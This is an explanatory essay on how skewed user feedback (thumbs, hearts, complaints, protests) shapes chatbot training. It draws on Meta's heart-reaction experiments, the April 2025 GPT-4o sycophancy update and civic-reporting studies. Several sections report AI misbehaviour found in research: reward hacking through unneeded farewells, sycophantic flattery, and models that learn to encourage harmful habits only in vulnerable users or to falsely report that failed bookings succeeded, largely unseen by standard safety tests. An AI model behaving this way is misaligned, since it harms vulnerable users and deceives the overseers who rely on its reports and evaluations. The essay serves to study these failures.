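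*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study estimating which occupations could make use of AI, used two samples of conversations with the free Copilot chatbot. One had about 100,000 conversations drawn from all US use, and the other was drawn from conversations with at least one thumbs rating. The researchers did most of their analysis on the first sample because of possible "strong selection bias" in the second. The two samples agreed on which kinds of task went well. Activities with more positive ratings also tended to have more conversations in which an AI classifier judged that Copilot had completed the task. This supports using thumbs ratings to compare types of task, but it does not show that raters resemble other users.

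Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Such conversations became more common in user feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because people used Claude differently, because the models had changed, or because different users were giving feedback.

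AI companies do not publish the number of ratings per user, the share that comes from the heaviest raters, or a comparison of raters with all users. The first two would show how concentrated the feedback is. If a chatbot receives 10,000 ratings, they could come from 5,000 people who leave two each, or half could come from 50 people who leave 100 each. In the second case, those 50 people would count for as much as all other raters combined. The comparison would show whether raters differ from users as a whole in age, language or what they use the chatbot for.

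### What stops people from giving useful feedback

Some people don't know that they can give feedback. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 35% of respondents who had used none of the three channels gave this reason, more than any other. Others know but find it difficult or not worth the effort, especially when they would have to explain what went wrong.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, began by interviewing 16 people about what they do when a conversation with a chatbot goes badly. Eleven were experienced users from large technology companies and academic institutions. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, mostly used chatbots for simpler purposes such as factual questions and clothing recommendations. The researchers identified four barriers:

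- **Common ground:** The chatbot loses track of the goal, so the user has to keep restating it or start again.
- **Verifiability:** Checking whether an answer is true, or whether the chatbot has followed a correction, takes too much work.
- **Communication:** The user can't put the problem into words, and the chatbot doesn't ask what they mean.
- **Informativeness:** The chatbot gives too much or too little, and the user replies with something too brief to help, such as a request to try again.

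The verifiability barrier can prevent feedback because users who don't check an answer may not notice a problem. Several interviewees said they only skimmed answers or copied them without checking when they were short of time. The other barriers mostly affect people who know that something is wrong. For example, one interviewee knew what they wanted but couldn't explain it to the model.

Interviewees often began by repeating or rephrasing their request. If that failed, many started a new conversation, tried another company's chatbot or did the work themselves. Most of these responses are what Hirschman called exit. Giving up was especially common among the five inexperienced users, who did not realize they could correct the chatbot.

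The 16 interviews suggest that users sometimes don't give feedback because of how the product is designed, though they can't show how common each barrier is among chatbot users. In a second study, 20 people completed one writing task with ChatGPT and another with an interface that let them comment on specific passages and helped them clarify vague complaints. Their feedback was more frequent and more useful with the new interface.

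### Feedback in the conversation itself

A user who replies "that's the wrong year" has given feedback without pressing a rating button. Researchers call this implicit or naturally occurring feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses one category for praise and four for negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and how to fix it, and asking for missing information.

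Estimates of how often users give feedback in their messages depend on which conversations and messages researchers count. Liu, Zhang and Choi labeled 108 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the messages users sent after their first, most of it negative. But 74 of these conversations came from a collection that other researchers had already labeled for feedback, and the other 34 all had at least two user messages. By contrast, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues cite a dataset called WildFeedback, which found feedback in only about 4% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations.

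Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect positive or negative sentiment in the Google developers' messages. They found it in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. Negative turns outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. The model's labels matched those of human readers in 75% of a checked sample, which means many individual labels are wrong.

### Too noisy to learn from?

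Liu, Zhang and Choi found reasons to be cautious about training on this feedback. Some users praised the chatbot for helping with harmful requests, so praise did not reliably indicate good behavior. Feedback was also hard to detect automatically. When GPT-4o-mini labeled every user message in a conversation, about 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback, and it missed about 64% of the messages with feedback.

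The researchers also tested whether users' complaints could help train better models. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models on the rewrites. They then tested the smaller models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

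| Training data for Vicuna-7B, from one set of conversations | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Answers rewritten without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Answers rewritten with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Seeing the complaints helped on the short questions but hurt on the harder ones. This may be because the WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows them less closely.

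In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback is useful and that the usual way of testing it hides the benefit. They took answers from 1,000 real cases in which a user had objected and had models revise them with and without the user's feedback. The larger model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. For a smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

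Another AI model then chose the better of the two revisions, as in many evaluations. When only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. An evaluation relying on this judge would often penalize real corrections.

The evidence is weaker for real conversations than for answers to which the researchers had deliberately added errors. In both cases, the researchers used an AI model to judge whether a revision had fixed the problem. Its judgments agreed well with human ones on the deliberate errors but only slightly on real conversations. The larger model still benefited from feedback on the deliberate errors, fixing 96% of them with it and 86% without it.

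Liu, Zhang and Choi's results partly support this criticism of AI judges. When their automated scorer was given only the original request, it chose the answer written using the user's complaint over one written from scratch in 19% of comparisons. When it was also given the complaint, the share rose to 48%. The result therefore depends heavily on what the scorer is given, but even with the complaint, it showed no preference for the answer that took the complaint into account.

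The two studies also tested different uses of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that a complaint can help fix the answer it is about, but they did not show that training on many complaints improves a model's answers to other people. They judged that only about half of the feedback in real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the chatbot should change that recipe but not start giving everyone vegan ones.

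### Does reading conversations widen the group heard?

Reading conversations produces more feedback than collecting ratings, and it can include people who would never press a thumbs button. Users often correct a chatbot to get their task done, so a correction takes less extra effort than a rating. But Nam and colleagues counted turns and conversations with feedback, not the people who gave it, so the additional feedback could come from many developers who had never left ratings or mostly from those who already had.

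Their method also omits many lighter users. They sampled only developers who had made more than 10 requests, a cutoff based on median use. They also could not analyze conversations with only one user message, about a third of the total, because a first message has no earlier answer to react to. If a developer got a useless answer and closed the window, the analysis could not detect that failure.

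Longer conversations give people more chances to react, so counting every reaction equally still favors heavy users. Selecting conversations by language can narrow the group further. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only English conversations, but more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use another language.

The five inexperienced users in Sharma, Zhang and colleagues' interviews did not know they could correct a chatbot, and often gave up instead. A company might hope to hear from such users by reading their conversations, but it would find little feedback there.

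## What models learn from user ratings

Few chatbot users rate answers, but when a company trains a model on their ratings, the answers change for everyone. Meta's experiment with heart reactions is the best-documented example, because Han and colleagues published both the training method and the results from live users.

### Training on hearts

Meta's chatbot collects several kinds of reaction. To choose among them, Han and colleagues checked which ones predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. Users whose first-day rate of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying active, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The same difference in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. But these figures compare different people, and someone who enjoys chatting with an AI may both leave more hearts and come back more often. A chatbot that collects more hearts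 would therefore not necessarily bring more users back.

In the reward model's training data, an answer without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user had liked it without reacting or had never discovered the hearts.

Hearts are so rare that a model could be right 99.9% of the time by predicting that no message will get one. Raising their share of the examples from 0.1% to 10% makes that shortcut much less useful. At the normal rate, it would take about 100 million messages to collect the 100,000 hearts in the training data. The higher share gives each message with a heart about 111 times as much weight, relative to a message without one, as it would have in a random sample. But it does not change who left the hearts. If a small group of users left most of them, that group's taste still dominates the positive examples.

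The resulting reward model predicted hearts well. Given one message that received a heart and one that did not, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained on hearts, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts. However, it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only the chatbot's tone or style.

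They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
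| Mistaken refusals in testing | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase raises the number of hearts per million prompts from 1,000 to about 1,280. The other 998,720 answers received no heart, and we can't tell from the number of hearts whether the people who got those answers were more satisfied than before.

The increase for the moderate version is also less certain than it looks. With the margin of error included, Han and colleagues' estimate ranges from about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. They calculated these ranges as if every prompt were independent, but one person sends many prompts, and a few people who leave hearts freely can move the total, so the true ranges are probably wider. A wider range for the aggressive version would still exclude zero, but one for the moderate version might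 not.

Han and colleagues report the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary, and only the difference between two scores has a clear meaning. The helpfulness model learned from pairs of answers that paid annotators had compared, using a standard formula:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

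If the published scores are on this scale, a difference of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. They would prefer it to the moderate version's about 52% of the time. The loss is therefore modest, but it was judged by annotators, who, like the people who leave hearts, are not a random sample of users.

### What a heart rewards

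After training on heart reactions, the chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Its answers stayed about the same length, but it ended about half as many with a follow-up question. It also said goodbye more often, sometimes when the user wasn't leaving. In the aggressive version, a user who typed gibberish could get repeated farewells.

The goodbyes come from users' habit of leaving a heart as they finish a chat. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model learned that farewells attract hearts, so the chatbot learned to produce farewells. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted. Recruiting a broader group of raters would not solve it, because it could happen even if every user left hearts, as long as people used them to say goodbye. Han and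 colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness.

The cheerfulness may come more from which users react. The chatbot learns by comparing answers to the same prompt, so an answer about spreadsheets never competes with one about loneliness, and getting more hearts in warmer conversations does not directly push the chatbot toward those subjects. But the reward model also applies what it learned from warm conversations to spreadsheets. Among four answers with correct formulas, it may score the friendliest one highest. If people with spreadsheet questions left hearts just as often, the reward model would have more evidence of what they value, such as a formula that works the first time.

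The live results fit this explanation. Among the chatbot's ten most common uses, hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, which are close to the subjects that drew most of the hearts used in training.

Han and colleagues do not report how many people left the hearts or compare them with other users, so it is harder to tell whether their tastes differ from those of other users who have the same kind of conversation. Retraining the chatbot with at most one heart counted per person would show how much the most frequent reactors influence it. Asking a random sample of users to choose between the old and new versions would show whether the majority who leave no hearts share the reactors' preference.

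### From main reward to minor signal

Another Meta team reached a more cautious conclusion about ratings. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from paid annotators, who compared how engaging answers were. The team also trained models to predict five user actions, including leaving a heart or a thumbs-up and continuing the conversation.

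The researchers decided that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward, for several reasons:

- **Delayed feedback:** Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and leave one on the final answer. Training on thumbs therefore favors long answers over useful questions.
- **Ending bias:** Users typically leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
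- **Different rates for different uses:** The balance of positive and negative reactions varies between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can predict reactions by recognizing the type of conversation, without judging the answer.
- **Earlier messages:** A reward model can rely too much on how happy the user already seemed, instead of the quality of the latest answer.

The third problem follows from uneven participation. It also makes the 85% accuracy of Meta's heart model harder to interpret, since part of that accuracy could come from recognizing conversations in which people tend to leave hearts.

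A reward model trained on conversations with real users rated answers from the team's twelfth version higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. Another, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had pushed the chatbot toward answers that the reward model scored highly but could not score reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

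The company's developers still predict whether users will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but they use these predictions only as extra scores when selecting sample answers for training. They judge each new version by how much people use it, so the results include people who never rate anything. However, this measure counts more time with an AI character as a success even if the user would be better off spending less.

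### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Nie and colleagues link the ending bias in their data to the sycophancy that appeared in GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI has not said whether ChatGPT's ratings also cluster at the end of conversations, and it has published much less about its training than Meta has.

OpenAI said that each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal enough to allow sycophancy. The changes included the new thumbs signal, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data.

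For example, suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while an added thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The frank answer scores higher than the other when thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have a small weight, and lower when they have a larger one, even though nobody's opinion of either answer has changed. Two changes could also reverse the result together even if each is too small to do so alone. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights.

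Before launch, some expert testers worried about the change in tone and style, though OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to a favorable user trial, which measured thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night, to reduce the harm, it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

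OpenAI has not said who left the ratings, so the published evidence does not show that vocal users got the chatbot they wanted while everyone else was worse off. People who press thumbs-up might enjoy flattery more than others do, or most people might enjoy it in the moment and find it tiresome or harmful later.

OpenAI's first statement favors the latter explanation. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by showing both versions of the model to a random sample of users and comparing the choices of frequent raters with those of people who never rate. Asking again a few weeks later would show whether flattery loses its appeal.

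OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user tests look good. It promised an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users would try a model early and give direct feedback. These volunteers could catch obvious faults, including ones the company's own tests miss. But they would probably be keener than most users, so their approval would be weak evidence that everyone else would like the model.

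### When only 2% of users reward harm

Average ratings can also hide the fact that a model behaves well with most people but badly with a few. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied this with simulated users. In the main experiment, a chatbot acted as a therapist for users with problems such as smoking, gambling or violent urges. Some users were vulnerable, meaning they gave the chatbot high ratings when it encouraged their harmful behavior. The others preferred sound advice.

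The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, in repeated rounds:

1. The chatbot answered a set of users, whose background notes described their personalities.
2. Another language model played each user and rated the answer from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They trained the chatbot to produce more answers like the first group and fewer like the second.

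Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Notes on the vulnerable users described them as gullible or dependent on the therapist, but the effect reportedly also occurred without this explicit clue.

One might expect the majority to outvote such a small group. An example with invented ratings shows why it doesn't.

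| What the chatbot does | Rating from the vulnerable 2% | Rating from the other 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 5 | 8 | 7.94 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Because the chatbot can tell users apart, it can earn the highest average rating by treating them differently. If it had to treat everyone alike, the majority's ratings would favor sound advice. In this example, the vulnerable users make up 2% of the population and have 2% of the influence, so reweighting the feedback to match the population would change nothing.

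Training on extreme ratings could give vulnerable users a disproportionate influence on the model. A later study describes rounds of 160 conversations, with the ten highest-rated becoming positive examples. About three of the 160 would involve vulnerable users. If those three users gave the highest ratings, 2% of users would supply 30% of the positive examples. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also come disproportionately from people with strong reactions.

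The team found similar problems in other settings. The chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme. All the simulated users in these settings rewarded the harmful behavior in their feedback, so the results do not show how a small minority of users can affect a chatbot.

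### Remedies that partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which could make a harmful model look safer than it was.

They then used another AI model to find and remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter was best in every setting. The booking chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught much of the bad behavior, but the chatbot still learned some of it from borderline conversations that got through.

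Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting were vulnerable, the chatbot scored no differently than before training. General tests can miss the harmful behavior because they rarely contain the cues that trigger it. A company would be more likely to find it by examining each kind of user's conversations separately.

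### How far the simulations apply

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly because doing so could harm them. They concede that some of their settings are unrealistic, such as the one in which the booking tool always fails. They argue that the result requires only a small minority of people to reward harmful answers, and that such a minority plausibly exists. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether a model would learn to find and exploit the same weakness in a real company's training, because real ratings are rarer and less consistent than simulated ones.

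Simulated users can also behave unlike people. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that human users were less sycophantic than the chatbots they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic. The experiments measured how users conversed, not how they rated answers, but the result is a reason for caution about any loop in which a language model stands in for the public.

The original model was small and is now old. Williams and colleagues found that training on user feedback also produced harmful behavior in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior). *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) compared model sizes more systematically, training 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and measuring how much more harmfully each treated vulnerable users than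 other users.

| Setting | Correlation between model size and exploitation |
|---|---|
| Therapy for an existing problem | −0.84 |
| Advice about trying something harmful for the first time | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in the therapy setting and more exploitative in the other two. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to stop larger models from doing more harm than smaller ones. Larger models became clearly safer only after the researchers also stated which users were vulnerable and removed differences in writing style. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit signs of vulnerability but are also better at exploiting subtle ones, such as a message that seems to ask for approval.

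In the therapy setting, two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training became roughly as exploitative as the smallest chatbots, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no such behavior. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method they used, which can reinforce only answers that a model already produces. Safety training makes harmful answers rare, so the method has few to reinforce.

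This study does not directly test the 2% result, because half of its simulated users were vulnerable. It also does not show what would happen with today's largest models, which are far bigger than those it studied and have more safety training. The reversal between settings is a reason not to assume that these larger models would be safer in every setting.

A small group can also influence a model on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed experimentally that one user's ratings can shift a small model's answers for everyone.

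### The return of GPT-4o

Users can also influence an AI company by protesting in public. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without notice. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, describes the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest complaint when OpenAI's team took questions on Reddit. One user said that GPT-5 might be better for coding, but that some people relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role-play and "emotional nuance".

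The next day, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By August 12, all paying users could select it.

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The announcement set off another protest. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a podcast host interviewing Altman described receiving thousands of messages about the model during the recording. Some users tried to build their own copies.

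The article estimates that 0.1% would be about 100,000 people if ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. The real number may be higher, because Willison puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025. If 300 million people used it on a typical day, 0.1% would be 300,000.

### Did the protesters speak for anyone else?

The 0.1% figure is the number of GPT-4o users divided by all users, including people on the free plan, who could not select the model. It therefore does not establish that a tiny group forced OpenAI to keep a model that hardly anyone wanted. The share among paying users can't be calculated from OpenAI's announcement, which does not include the number of paying users.

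| If this share of daily users paid | GPT-4o's daily share among paying users |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 1% |

The correction could multiply the figure by 10 or even 50, and the figure understates the demand in August for other reasons too. GPT-4o had been the default for most people before GPT-5, but after it returned they had to select it. Someone who used it once a week would appear in the figure on only one day in seven. Some of the people who complained may have canceled their subscriptions before January. Others may have moved to newer models because OpenAI had made them warmer in response to the complaints, so their absence from the figure could mean the protest succeeded.

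Even so, a few percent of paying users is a small minority. The people most attached to GPT-4o had the strongest reason to keep selecting it, so its share would probably have been much larger if most subscribers had badly missed it. The figure is reasonable evidence that the campaigners of February 2026 did not represent most paying users. It is weak evidence about August 2025, when nobody had yet been able to choose between the models under the new arrangement. A survey of randomly selected users that month, including those on the free plan, would have been more informative than either the complaints or the later usage figure.

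An unrepresentative protest can still deserve a response. Restoring GPT-4o as an option helped the people who wanted it, and everyone else could ignore it, although OpenAI had to pay to run another model. Changing the default, however, applies the protesters' preferences to people who never expressed them. OpenAI did some of both. It wrote in its announcement that feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with changes to their personality and more support for creative work. It also added settings for warmth and enthusiasm, which let users choose for themselves. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much the default changed or whether it had checked that other users wanted the change.

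Supporters of GPT-4o were still asking for it in October, eight months after its retirement, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese technology report. One supporter proposed that OpenAI release the finished model for people to run themselves, which would serve its admirers without requiring the company to keep it in ChatGPT. In November, OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. Blake reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) that fans of GPT-5.6 considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

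## How the skew changes over repeated rounds

OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users protested in August 2025, and users protested again when the company announced the model's retirement the following January. Responding to complaints can teach people that speaking up works, which gives them more influence over the next change. The skew can also grow because poorly served users leave and stop giving feedback. Other effects shrink it. For example, users whose problems have gone away have less to complain about.

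### A two-group illustration

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how an imbalance can grow. An app has two groups of 500 users, A and B. In each round, 10% of A's members and 2% of B's send feedback. The tilt, z, is A's share of the feedback. The developer serves each group according to its share, and better-served users are more likely to stay:

share of A that stays = 0.9 + 0.1z

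share of B that stays = 0.9 + 0.1(1 − z)

In round 1, A sends 50 pieces of feedback and B sends 10, so z is 50/60, or 83.3%. A then keeps 98.3% of its members and B keeps 91.7%. In round 2, people in both groups are as willing to speak as before, but A's share of the feedback rises because B has lost a larger fraction of its members.

| Round | Members of A | Members of B | A's share of feedback |
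|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 83.3% |
| 2 | 492 | 458 | 84.3% |
| 3 | 484 | 420 | 85.2% |
| 4 | 477 | 384 | 86.1% |
| 5 | 470 | 351 | 87.0% |
| 10 | 444 | 221 | 91.0% |
| 20 | 417 | 83 | 96.2% |

By round 5, B has lost 30% of its members, but A's share of the feedback has risen by less than 4 percentage points, so a developer who watched only the feedback would hardly notice the loss.

B always loses five times as many members as A, because its members are a fifth as likely to send feedback. If the process continues without new users, B disappears and A levels off at 400. If 25 people joined each group every round, B would instead fall toward 250 members, while A would keep growing.

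Now suppose that the feedback rate of A's satisfied members drops by a fifth each round, from 10% to 8%, then 6.4%, and so on. If everything else stays as in the original model, A's share of the feedback falls to 72.4% by round 5 instead of rising to 87.0%. But B still has only 359 members by then, compared with 351 in the original model, because A has supplied most of the feedback in every round. The feedback can therefore become more balanced while B's members keep leaving.

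### When repairs reduce the imbalance

Repairs can correct a skewed ranking because they remove the problems that vocal people report. In the earlier example of two districts, crews who fill every reported pothole leave 40 in District A and 160 in District B. If no new potholes appear and residents report the remaining ones at the same rates as before (60% in A and 20% in B), they will next report 24 in A and 32 in B, and the city will send its crews to B first.

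If new potholes keep appearing, the correction is incomplete. Suppose each district gets 30 new potholes per round and the city fills all those that residents report. Each district eventually sends 30 reports per round, matching the number of new potholes. But at the start of each round, A has 50 unfilled potholes and B has 150, because potholes in B go unreported for longer.

This correction also requires enough crews to handle every report. If the city can fill only 30 potholes a round and goes to the district with more reports, B may wait much longer. Chatbot training has no close equivalent to this correction, because a user who enjoys a warm answer may want the next one to be warm too.

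### Do people report again after a fix?

FixMyStreet is a British website that forwards reports of potholes, broken streetlights and similar problems to local councils. *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation* (Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, 2017) used 399,364 of the site's reports, from 154,957 people, to study whether a successful first report led to a second. The median user filed one report, while the busiest filed 2,108, which the charity behind the site confirmed were genuine.

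In the raw data, 24.1% of people whose first problem was marked as fixed reported again, compared with 13.6% of the others. But reporters had marked most of the fixes themselves, and someone who returns to the site to do that is already unusually engaged. The researchers therefore excluded these people and considered only fixes marked by the council or another user within 35 days. They then counted further reports sent after day 35 and within a year of the first report.

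In this narrower comparison, 18.2% of people reported again after a fix, compared with 11.6% without one, a relative increase of 57%. If the fix caused the whole difference, almost two-thirds of those who returned after a fix would have returned anyway. The fix may have caused only part of it, because councils may respond more readily to clear reports, and people who write clear reports may also be more likely to report again. Adjusting for detailed problem categories changed the estimate little.

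The paper is inconsistent about the longer term. According to its text, a fix had a small effect on the total number of later reports, and mattered less than whether the person had attached a photo, a sign of keenness. But in its table of results, the fix has the larger coefficient, which implies about twice as many later reports.

If reports from two groups are equally likely to bring a fix, and a fix encourages both equally, their shares of the feedback stay the same even if the return rate rises. The skew grows if one group gets more responses per report. Developers reply to a larger share of men's app reviews than women's, for example, but the study that found this did not test whether a reply leads to another review.

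### Repairs that encourage the neighbors

*Broken Cities* (Trucco, 2017) tested how repairs affect later complaints in an experiment in Buenos Aires. The city had 1,096 unresolved complaints about broken sidewalks, each from a different person and block, and randomly chose 509 for early repair. Over the next month, complaints about other problems rose by about 20% on those blocks and the adjoining ones.

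Most of the additional complaints came from people who had not filed one since at least January 2013, when the records began to identify complainants. The people who had reported the broken sidewalks did not ask for other work, although they complained more about faults in the repairs. One possible reason this differs from the FixMyStreet result is that the Buenos Aires complaints had been waiting 270 days on average. Trucco found that the longer a block had waited for its repair, the less its complaints increased.

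Trucco also looked at work by utility companies, which dig up sidewalks just as visibly, and found no increase in complaints. This suggests that residents were reacting to the city's responsiveness, not simply being reminded of other problems.

This effect can widen the gap between neighborhoods even if the city treats every report equally. The city makes repairs where people complain, and those repairs encourage others nearby to complain too. A neighborhood that sends no complaints gets neither. Within a neighborhood, however, the same effect makes the feedback more representative, because it brings in people who had been silent.

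The cycle continues only if the new complaints also lead to repairs. Trucco found some evidence that they do. In the six months after the experiment, the city was more likely to do tree work on blocks chosen for sidewalk repairs, but only where many complaints about trees had already built up. With a fixed budget, more tree work on those blocks would mean less work elsewhere. Most of the increase in complaints came in the first month, so one sidewalk repair was probably too small to start a lasting cycle.

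### When nobody responds

*Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma* (Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs, 2019) studied what happens when people who report problems hear nothing back. The researchers recruited residents of Kampala, Uganda, to report on garbage collection by text message. In randomly chosen neighborhoods, the city acted on the reports and told residents how it was using them. In the others, it did neither until the study ended.

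Among people recruited the previous November, about 27% sent at least one usable report where the city responded, compared with 17.5% where it did not. Those who got responses also sent 79% more reports on average. New recruits did not clearly send more when the city responded, perhaps because they had not yet had time to decide that reporting was pointless. The experiment combined messages with action, so it cannot show which of the two kept people involved.

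Buntaine and colleagues describe a trap in which people who expect no response do not report, and so never find out whether the city would respond. Without their reports, the city lacks the information it needs to improve. A neighborhood that gave up on reporting years ago may therefore stay silent even after the city starts answering everyone.

### When poorly served users leave

In the two-group illustration, B loses members because they send less feedback. A group can also shrink even when all users contribute data at the same rate. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) studies this problem in systems such as speech recognizers, which developers may retrain on data from current users. Standard training minimizes the average error, so a small group has little influence on the result. If its members encounter more errors and leave, the group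 has even less influence in the next round.

Their model follows each group from round to round:

users next round = current users × share who stay + new users

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's error rises. In one example, the system has to give everyone the same number, but half of the users want −1 and half want +1. The error is the squared distance between the system's number and the one a user wants, so an answer of 0 serves both groups equally.

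Suppose the group that wants +1 grows to 55% of users. The answer with the lowest average error is now 0.1, which gives that group an error of 0.81 and the other 1.21. If the share of each group that stays is e^(−error), the larger group keeps 44% of its users and the smaller one keeps 30%. Even if equal numbers of new users join both groups, the larger group's share continues to grow.

Hashimoto and colleagues proved that an even split between two groups of users is unstable when helping one group harms the other enough and users are sensitive enough to errors. They also simulated a classifier that began with two equal groups and similar accuracy for both. Random fluctuations gave one group a slight advantage, and after 500 rounds the other supplied almost none of the data and got poor results.

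To see how people might react, the researchers asked paid online workers to retype tweets using an autocomplete system. Some workers received tweets associated with African-American English and others received tweets in Standard American English. Afterwards, 1,000 participants rated the system and said whether they would keep using it, and the researchers used these answers to simulate later rounds. The workers were assigned a dialect at random, so they were not necessarily typing as they normally would. Participants who said they would stop using the system also may not have done so in practice.

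Hashimoto and colleagues tried an alternative training method that gives more weight to examples with high errors, without using group labels. For the African-American English tweets, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to continue rose from 70% to 85%. Results for the other tweets were slightly worse. Malicious or mistaken data can also produce high errors, so the method may give it more weight too.

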